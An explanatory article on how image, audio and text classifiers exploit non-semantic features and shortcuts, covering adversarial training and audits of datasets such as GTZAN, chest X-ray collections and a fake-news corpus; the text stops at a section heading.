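# Non-semantic features in classifiers and how they raise accuracy

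## What non-semantic features are and what it means for them to raise accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "normal" for a chest X-ray. The program receives the picture as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel of a colour image. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. A training procedure sets their values using pictures that people have labelled, without any description of what a cat is.

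Networks that learn in this way can come to rely on non-semantic features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a person would not recognize as part of the class. Examples might be a faint ripple across the image or a few scattered pixels near the border. A faithful explanation of a classifier's output, meaning one that matches what the model computes whether or not it makes sense to people, would have to include these patterns.

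### How training rewards any predictive signal

Standard training adjusts a network's parameters many thousands of times to reduce its loss, a score that is close to zero when the network assigns a high probability to the correct label and grows as that probability falls. At each step, the training procedure calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the average loss, then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this process gives no special preference to tails and ears. Any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well is just as good for reducing the loss.

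Developers check the trained network on a test set, which consists of labelled images not used in training. They usually create it by shuffling one collection and splitting it in two. Because both parts come from the same source, the network's score on the test set is called in-distribution accuracy. This test exposes overfitting, where a network has memorised peculiarities of individual training images that do not recur in the test images. But a network that relies on a signal found throughout the collection still scores well, because the test images contain that signal too.

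In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three succeed on test images with the same layout, so the score can't be used to tell which one the network has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because the network had learned location. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned this rule, so the rule a network learns depends on its design as well as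 on the data.

Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut. It performs well on standard benchmarks but fails where the intended rule would still work. Out-of-distribution accuracy distinguishes the two. It is measured on images from another source or on images altered in ways absent from training. Their examples include a classifier that recognised cows on grassland but not at the beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, in part from a metal token visible on the scan. Since hospitals differ in how many pneumonia patients they see, knowing the hospital was enough for reasonably good predictions, but accuracy dropped on scans from new hospitals. The same researchers concede that which rule counts as "intended" is a human judgement, and in the star and moon example, the images themselves do not make shape the right answer.

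### Useful features and robust features

"Feature" has a precise meaning in this literature. For Ilyas and colleagues a feature is any function f that takes an input x and returns a number, for instance a measure of how furry an image is. They consider two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and rescale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

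E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data. In plain words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. With the rescaling, the average cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the feature reproduces the label perfectly.

The formula also shows why standard training does not distinguish semantic features from non-semantic ones. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier's prediction as the sign of a weighted sum of features. In their simplest version, the loss is minus the average of y times that sum, so each feature contributes minus its weight times E[ y · f(x) ]. A positive weight on any useful feature therefore lowers the loss, whatever the feature's other properties.

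For robustness the definition brings in an adversary who may add a small change δ to the input, chosen from a set of allowed changes. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ

so that the feature still points towards the correct class, on average, after the most damaging change the adversary can make to each image. A useful feature that fails this test for every γ, including zero, is a useful non-robust feature. It helps on ordinary images, and an adversary can turn it against the correct label.

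An adversary can reduce the usefulness of two equally useful features by very different amounts. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the adversary can change each number by at most 4/255, a common limit in experiments. The first feature is the image's average brightness, which we assume varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25. After the feature is rescaled to unit variance, the worst allowed change moves it by about 0.06, so a usefulness of 0.3 falls to about 0.24. The second feature adds up all 3,072 numbers with a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs. If the numbers vary independently, again with a standard deviation of 0.25, unit variance requires a weight of about 0.072 on each. The adversary raises every number with a plus sign and lowers every number with a minus sign, which moves the feature by about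 3.5 in total, so a usefulness of 0.3 becomes roughly −3.2. Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so these figures only illustrate how many imperceptible changes can add up when they all push a feature the same way.

A feature can meet this definition of "useful and non-robust" merely by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, even though the mixture carries no separate signal about the class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and address it with an experiment. They trained a network on images that looked mislabeled, in which only the adversarial signals matched the labels. The network could still classify ordinary images, which it could not have learned to do from such mixtures.

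### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

The adversary in these definitions corresponds to a practical computation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a search for the change that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value

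Here L is the loss, θ stands for the parameters of the trained network, and ε is the size limit. The solution is an adversarial perturbation. Researchers mostly use projected gradient descent to find one. This method computes which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss, moves every value a small step in that direction, trims any that have left the allowed range, and repeats. A variant picks a wrong label in advance and minimises the loss for that label, so that the network predicts it.

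Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed δ ]

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. Features that a small change can reverse now raise the loss, so training discourages their use and produces a robust model. If the inner maximum were exact, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the network on the data where the loss was measured. In practice the search is approximate. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it ended at very similar loss values. This suggests that gradient-based attacks will rarely find a much higher loss, though they do not claim to have proved it. The guarantee also covers only the allowed changes, so a network that resists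 changes of 4/255 per pixel may still fail on blurred or rotated images.

### Three properties that often get confused

Discussions of non-semantic features tend to conflate three properties: people cannot recognise the pattern, a small chosen change can reverse it, and it stops working outside the dataset. These properties often occur together. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) treat the first two as one, reasoning that easily reversed features generally look like noise to people. They illustrate the link with attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a scan of a right kidney, a robust model's map concentrated on the relevant anatomy, while a standard model's map looked like noise and changed markedly after a slight perturbation. However, this is only one image, and the properties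 can occur separately.

| Signal | Unrecognisable to people? | Reversible by a small change? | Fails outside the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler beside a skin lesion | No | No, the ruler stays visible | Yes |
| Fine detail within a cat's whiskers | Only in isolation | Yes | No reason to expect it |
| Non-robust features in small chest X-rays | Yes | Yes | Not under the alterations tested |
| Signal of a patient's race in X-rays | Yes | Not by clipping brightness | Not known to |

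The ruler is the standard example of a recognisable shortcut. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers, which appeared in photographs where dermatologists already suspected cancer. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset of annotated artefacts in skin images, describes ruler markings as straight, high-contrast lines. The markings are easy to see and have nothing to do with the disease.

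The whiskers example comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021). They distinguish non-robust features that respond to accidents of the dataset from those that respond to small parts of something recognisable, such as a dog's nose. The second kind look meaningless in isolation, but they respond to part of the animal. They also separate a feature, which is a function the network computes, from a pattern, which is the information in the image that the function responds to. A tiny change to an image leaves the ruler, which is the pattern, in plain view, but it might still defeat the feature the network uses to detect it.

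Mouton and colleagues trained networks on only the non-robust features of five medical image collections, then tested them on images with added noise, blur, altered contrast and similar corruptions. Accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on four of the collections but stayed high on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. A feature that can be destroyed by an adversarial perturbation can therefore survive corruptions that don't target it.

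The last row concerns networks that predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images. The researchers could not identify any factor that explained the predictions, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. They suspected bone density, which shows up as brightness, so they clipped the images to remove differences in brightness. The networks still reached an "area under the curve" of 0.94 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*. Clipping is a blunter test than an adversarial perturbation, so this result shows resistance to only one kind of change. Carter and colleagues give stronger evidence that unrecognisable patterns need not be fragile. They found that adversarially trained networks also made confident decisions from sets of pixels in which people could see nothing.

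Shortcuts fail to varying degrees outside the dataset they were learned from. *What do neural networks learn in image classification* (2023) finds that some shortcuts based on particular spatial frequencies (coarse or fine detail) carry over from one dataset to another. Testing on a second dataset therefore exposes a shortcut only if that dataset lacks the signal the shortcut relies on.

### Four meanings of "raises accuracy"

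The claim that non-semantic patterns raise accuracy can refer to four quite different experiments, and a result from one is weak evidence of what the others would show.

In the most literal sense, non-semantic features raise accuracy when a signal already in the data improves the test score. Mouton and colleagues report 88.55% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) for a standard network on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, against 76.08% for an adversarially trained one. They attribute the gap to non-robust features. Adversarial training changes more about a network than its use of such features, so the 12-point gap is only a rough indication of their value. The advantage also depends on the test images. On corrupted versions, the standard network did worse, scoring 24.89% against 45.78% for the adversarially trained one.

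A second kind of experiment adds a pattern to each test image after looking up the correct answer. *Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) takes the formula for an adversarial perturbation and replaces "maximise" with "minimise", so that the change makes the network more confident in the true label. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, imperceptible changes raised one network's accuracy from 72.30% to 100%. Accuracy reached 98.37% even with changes so large that they destroyed the visible content of the picture. Finding these changes requires the true label, so the experimenter puts information about the answer into the input, which is called label leakage. The perfect score therefore measures how easily small changes can steer the network, and the method cannot classify an image whose label is unknown.

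Researchers can also add one fixed pattern to every image, whatever its class. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) learned such a pattern, a border 30 pixels wide, for CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with short texts. They fitted the border on labelled training images, left CLIP's parameters unchanged, and then added it to test images without using the test labels. Average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 54.2% to 78.2%. Since every image receives the same border, the border cannot reveal the class of any image. It raises accuracy by adjusting the network to the task. Using a single pattern does not by itself guarantee that a gain comes from such an adjustment. Kim and colleagues also computed one perturbation for many images, but they tested it on the same images whose labels they had used to compute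 it.

Finally, developers can alter the training data without altering the test images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) added adversarial images to the training data and processed them with separate normalisation settings, because adversarial images have different statistics from ordinary ones. This raised a large network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, by 0.7 percentage points. The test images don't contain the added patterns, so the gain doesn't show whether the training made the network rely more on non-semantic features or less.

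## Audits of datasets and deployed classifiers

In an audit, investigators start with a classifier that already scores well, or with its dataset, and look for the signals that produce the score. Some train a second classifier on a suspected signal alone. Others remove the signal from the test data, or test on data where it no longer correlates with the label. Depending on the method, an audit may show that a signal is decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the input, or that a particular classifier uses it. A classifier uses a signal if changing only that signal changes the classifier's output. Evidence of decoding is much easier to collect than evidence of use.

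### Inaudible sound in music genre recognition

GTZAN, a benchmark for recognising musical genres, contains 1,000 thirty-second clips, 100 from each of ten genres. In *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, Andén and Mallat (2013) reported an error rate of 8.6% on it, compared with 18.0% for a conventional representation of sound. Their system passes each recording through filters that measure the energy in narrow frequency bands, then through further filters that measure how this energy fluctuates. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then assigns the genre by comparing these measurements with those from selected training clips.

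Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, set out to explain this success. They found that some of the filter bank's bands lie below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing. In the simplest version of the system, 12 of the 85 measurements come from these bands. They trained a decision tree, which applies a series of threshold rules, on those 12 measurements alone. It reached 60.40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

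So the genre labels could be predicted from sound that nobody can hear. To find out whether the original kind of classifier used that sound, the team filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, a thousandfold cut in power. They heard no difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions. The accuracy of the simplest system fell from 79.20% to 31.60%. Systems with more layers of filters lost less: one fell from 88.00% to 50.80% and another from 83.60% to 64.80%.

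These drops show that the classifier depends on inaudible content, but they probably overstate how much that content added to its accuracy. The system works with the logarithm of each band's energy, and such strong filtering produces values unlike those in the training data. These unfamiliar values alone could make the classifier mislabel clips that had enough audible content to classify correctly. Retraining on filtered recordings would separate this effect from the loss of inaudible content, and the researchers recommend filtering before training.

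GTZAN also has duplicate clips and several clips by the same artist. When Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues removed 70 repeated or distorted recordings and kept each artist's clips in either the training or the test data, the decision tree's accuracy fell from 60.40% to 22.47%. Much of the inaudible signal therefore probably identified artists or recordings, and through them the genre. On the cleaned split, the simplest full system still depended on the inaudible signal, scoring 54.96% on the original test clips and 22.42% on the filtered ones.

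Sturm calls such systems "horses", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. In *The “Horse” Inside* (2016), Sturm audited another leading music system and concluded that its apparent musical intelligence was deceptive. Rodríguez-Algarra later wrote a doctoral thesis on the underlying problem, confounding, in which some factor outside the task varies with the labels.

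### Hospital identity in chest X-rays

In medicine, the confounding factor is often the place where a scan was made. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues include among their examples of shortcuts. Zech's team reproduced a published network, trained it on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used another 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network as an external test. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

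The network scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.931 on test images pooled from both training hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The pooled score is higher because pooling adds pairs that can be ranked correctly by hospital alone. Going by the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of pairs in the pooled test set consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. It ties on the 25% of pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this sort that used no information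 from the X-rays.

A network can exploit this only if it can tell the hospitals apart, which proved easy. A separate network trained to identify the source hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The researchers also divided each NIH image into a grid of 49 regions. On average, about 36 of these regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

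To test whether a classifier would use the hospital to predict pneumonia, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test set | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
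| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better hospital identity predicted the diagnosis in the training set, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but its performance on patients from Indiana did not improve. This is good evidence that the network used hospital identity, because the training sets differed only in how well that identity predicted the label. The estimates for Indiana are less certain because they rest on 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

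People can see some of the signals that identify a hospital, such as the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, whose appearance differs between sites. A network also separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's with 100% accuracy on 6,254 test images. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the emergency department used another manufacturer's equipment, whose images the archive stored with light and dark reversed. Tokens and reversed shades cannot be the whole explanation, because most regions of an image reveal its origin. Zech and colleagues suspect that subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress images also help identify the source.

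Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on X-ray collections with almost total confounding. Every positive image came from one source and every negative from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the detectors lost half their predictive performance. Detectors trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

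DeGrave and colleagues tested two explanations for the loss in performance other than shortcut learning. Simpler networks generalised no better, and the gap did not close when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then looked for the signals the classifiers used. Attribution maps often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, and the edges of the image. They also trained generative networks to make a negative X-ray resemble a positive one, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image.

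The researchers edited images by hand and found direct evidence that the detector used shortcuts. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the marker typical of the positive collection raised the detector's predicted odds of COVID-19, and the one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the detector responded to how the patient had been positioned. Both shortcuts were recognisable, since anyone can see a marker or a collarbone.

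Shortcuts can spread through foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, states that a shortcut in such a model's internal representation can pass to every classifier built on it. Pathology faces the same risk because laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue.

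### Race and diet

The networks that predicted self-reported race after brightness clipping were part of a much larger study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The study tested whether networks could predict race from several types of scan, though radiologists generally assume that race cannot be read from an X-ray. The networks' AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Performance remained high on datasets from other hospitals.

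The researchers tested whether characteristics that differ between racial groups on average could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. Breast density reached 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays reached at most 0.61. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for networks given the images.

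They also degraded the X-rays. The networks still performed well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, even when no anatomy was discernible. When a filter removed fine detail instead, performance fell substantially only once the images were heavily degraded. Reducing the resolution to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and some of the signal remained at 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases a ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole. A developer therefore could not remove the signal by deleting a single region or band of detail.

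Other groups have predicted race less accurately. Gichoya and colleagues discuss a study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which the AUC for race was only 0.66. They suggest that the cause was its training procedure, which adapted a network from other datasets by adjusting only the final layers. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, including at another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly, and the experiments suggested that these predictions depended on known confounders. The strong race signal in X-rays may therefore not exist in every type of medical image.

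*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on misleading language about AI, describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, but the attribution maps that accompanied its predictions were spurious. The article discusses this result alongside the ability of such networks to find chance patterns even in random numbers. Chance patterns fail on new patients, however. To predict diet in new patients, a network would have to use something that the X-ray records and that varies with diet, plausibly age, sex or the clinic that took the image. The result is useless for diagnosing eating habits, but it illustrates that a successful prediction is weak evidence of what an image visibly shows.

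### Camera and compression traces in visual encoders

Such traces can also come from the camera and software that every photograph passes through. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for them in 47 visual encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar lists. Developers often build classifiers on these embeddings without changing the encoder. Twenty-four of the encoders were trained on images paired with text, as CLIP was, 11 on labelled images, and 12 on images alone.

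The researchers paired each image's semantic label, which names its subject (such as "dog"), with a metadata label, which records how the image was produced (such as its compression setting or camera maker). They first tested whether a classifier could decode the metadata labels from image embeddings. For JPEG compression, which shrinks files by discarding detail, they saved images at six settings that differed in quality and colour storage. A linear classifier on the embeddings of some image-text encoders identified the correct setting more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Many of the differences between settings are too small to see.

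Testing for camera makers required more careful controls, because the subject of a photograph can indicate which camera took it. Bird photographers, for instance, favour long lenses. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, covered the central 95% of each image, and included no photographer in both the training and test sets. Classifiers on all the image-text encoders still identified the maker, out of nine, with more than 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

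They then tested whether these traces affect how a nearest-neighbour classifier recognises the subject of an image. This classifier finds the training images whose embeddings are most similar to the test image's and assigns the most common label among them. They used ten neighbours for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species. For each test image, they processed the training images in one of five ways.

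| Arrangement | Processing of training images in the same class | Processing of training images in other classes | Accuracy of sensitive encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same as test image | Same as test image | Reference |
| Paired | Same as test image | Different | Higher |
| Opposed | Different | Same as test image | Lower |
| All different | Different | Different | Usually slightly lower |
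| Random | Random | Random | Usually slightly lower |

The processing trace brings the test image closer to training images of its own class in the paired arrangement, and closer to those of the wrong classes in the opposed arrangement. JPEG compression changed accuracy the most, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method used in resizing had little effect. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, and encoders trained only on images were the least sensitive.

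The experimenter must know the class of each test image to construct the paired and opposed arrangements. The shifts therefore measure how sensitive an encoder is to processing, and nobody could obtain the paired gain on images of unknown class. But a carelessly assembled dataset can contain the same pairing by accident, as the COVID-19 collections did. Accuracy barely moved with random processing, which is closer to an ordinary mixed collection. A trace can therefore be present in the embedding but have little effect on accuracy unless it correlates with the labels.

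Camera type measurably affected a related task, finding a second photograph of the same scene. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with another digital camera, from the same angle and without flash. People would have no difficulty matching the pairs. Given one photograph of a pair as a query, an encoder had to rank the other above photographs of different scenes (distractors). The best encoders almost always succeeded when the distractors came from a different type of camera than the query. When they came from the same type, the success rate of an otherwise near-perfect encoder could fall below 85%.

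Image-text encoders probably retain traces of image processing partly because developers seldom distort images heavily during training. When Ramos and colleagues retrained one with random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring, the traces became much harder to decode and affected recognition much less. They do not think this is the full explanation, because some encoders store less information about compression even without such distortions.

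Compression causes particular trouble in datasets for detecting AI-generated images. If the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are uncompressed, a classifier can appear to detect AI by using compression alone. *Fake or JPEG?*, a 2024 paper by Grommelt and colleagues, reports that differences in JPEG compression can make evaluations misleading. Ramos and colleagues, who cite that paper, also note that some published detectors rely on nearest neighbours in the embeddings of unmodified image-text encoders. They presume that this works for the same reason that compression and camera traces can be decoded. Invisible traces are not always shortcuts in this task, because a detector should find the faint patterns that an image generator leaves. File format is a shortcut because it depends on how someone assembled the dataset.

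### A fake-news corpus and its subject field

Words are easier to inspect than pixels, and an auditor can remove suspected leaks from a text corpus one at a time. Verma (2026) did this in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* for a widely used collection of 44,898 news articles labelled real or fake. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it in both accuracy and F1. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. All 21,417 real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

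Each article also has a subject field, with values such as "worldnews" or "left-news". A classifier given this field but none of the text achieved an F1 of 1.000, because no subject value occurs in both classes.

A classifier that received only titles and article bodies had an F1 score of 0.9935, but that text still contained two leaks. The agency's name appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.37% of the test documents also occurred word for word in the training data. Removing the name lowered F1 by 0.0049, removing the duplicates lowered it by 0.0070, and removing both lowered it by 0.0121, to 0.9814. Verma attributes this last drop to closing three leaks, counting the subject field. But the classifier that scored 0.9935 had never received that field, so the drop reflects only the removal of the name and the duplicates.

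The remaining signal was writing style, spread across many words. Verma used linear classifiers, which give each word or word pair a single weight, so an auditor can see which ones they rely on. The words that counted most towards "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, while those that counted most towards "fake" included "video" and "getty images". People can read these words and might recognise an agency's house style in them, but the words have no bearing on whether a story is true. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.9263. Training on just 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.9334.

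To see whether the style signal would transfer, Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others. F1 for the best linear classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Part of this drop occurred because fake articles made up 46% of the original test set but only 12% of the new one, and F1 tends to fall when the class of interest becomes rarer. With the original proportion restored, F1 was 0.9427. DistilBERT, a pretrained neural network with about 66 million parameters, scored higher than the linear classifier on the ordinary test (0.9993) but much lower on new subjects (0.6886 at the restored proportion). It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects, so testing only on those subjects would not have revealed the drop. Splitting the articles by date instead of subject barely affected either classifier, presumably because house styles did not change over the period.

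Verma's last test used 1,267 short political statements from LIAR, a separate and larger collection. All three classifiers had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than labeling every statement real. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the statements average 18 words and the news articles 415, so the format changed along with the source. Still, classifiers that scored almost perfectly on the news corpus evidently had almost no ability to judge truth elsewhere.

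### What audits can miss

Auditors test for the signals they think of. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses a set of "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one known property of an image. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a COVID-19 dataset, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The tests showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. That result is reassuring only about properties that have a detective, and the tests could miss others, such as a telltale marker or an unusual patient position.

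Covering parts of the image is a broader method because the auditor needs to suspect only a region. *Mask of Truth* used such tests and reports clear evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The accuracy figures showed no sign of shortcuts in retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. The researchers caution that a shortcut could still be present, because a confounding signal may lie in the same place as the disease, and masking would then remove both. For the same reason, an attribution map that highlights the correct region does not prove that the network uses the correct feature there.

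Testing on another hospital's data can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their collections, and that differences in patient positioning recurred across them. If such a signal correlates with the diagnosis in both, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test. The half of the performance that remained in their experiment may therefore depend partly on shortcuts.

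A network may not use a feature even when that feature can be decoded from its internal representation. Suppose that a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, one that tracks cloudiness in the lungs and one that tracks the hospital, and computes its diagnosis from the first alone. A new classifier trained on both numbers will recover the hospital perfectly, yet changing the second number alters no diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from X-rays, and the success of those networks does not establish that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race. They present the finding as a risk, because a diagnostic network could come to depend on race and the doctors supervising it would be unable to tell from the image.

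Editing images is the most direct way to test whether a classifier uses a feature, as with the swapped side markers. *RoentMod*, a model that generates altered chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, extends this approach to findings that are hard to edit by hand. But auditors cannot edit a signal they cannot identify, and nobody has yet identified what reveals race in X-rays. The design of Zech and colleagues avoids this problem. An investigator could vary the correlation between race and diagnosis in the training data and check whether test performance changes with it. This requires each patient's recorded race but no knowledge of how race appears in the image. The experiment would show what networks learn under those conditions, but not whether a diagnostic network already in use depends on race.

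## Training on images that carry only adversarial signals

Ilyas and colleagues studied useful signals without first identifying them. They used a trained network to compute small changes to images that alter its predictions, then built a training set in which only those changes agreed with the labels. A new network trained on this set could still classify ordinary photographs.

### The relabelling experiment

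The main version uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels, with ten classes and 50,000 training images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a standard network on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network report the target class.
4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label, and discard the true label.
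5. Train a new network from scratch on the saved images, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

One rule for choosing targets gives every image the next class in CIFAR-10's fixed list. Deer follows cat, so a photograph of a cat gets the target "deer". Projected gradient descent then changes the photograph in 100 steps of size 0.1 towards "deer", keeping the total change within 0.5. These sizes are measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 3,072 numbers, which lie between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a total change of 0.5 would alter each number by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The picture still looks like the same cat, but the network classifies it as a deer, and it enters the new training set labelled "deer".

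In that set, every cat is labeled "deer", every deer "dog" and every dog "frog". All the labels look wrong to a person. The new network will classify an ordinary photograph of a deer as "dog" if it has learned from visible content, because the deer pictures had that label. It will classify the photograph as "deer" if it has learned from the perturbations, because the images labeled "deer" all contained changes computed to signal a deer.

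A different rule picks each target at random from all the classes, so an image's visible content is almost no guide to its label. Ilyas and colleagues tried both rules on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal. For Restricted ImageNet, they allowed a total change of 3. The percentages below are accuracies on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
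|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result does not depend on one set of test images.

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the dataset's nine groups combine 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dogs. If each original class supplies equally many test images, 58% of the pictures show dogs, and the overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on the other animals. However, a network could not have learned to answer "dog" every time from either relabelled set, because "dog" was not the most common label in either.

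These results show that adversarial signals alone can be enough for a network to classify ordinary images far better than chance. They do not measure how much a network trained on ordinary images relies on such signals. In the relabelled sets, adversarial signals are the only features, or almost the only ones, that help classify ordinary images, whereas an ordinary training set also contains features such as ears and tails that match the label. The same limit applies to the networks that Mouton and colleagues trained on the non-robust features of medical images.

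### Why fixed targets make a stricter test

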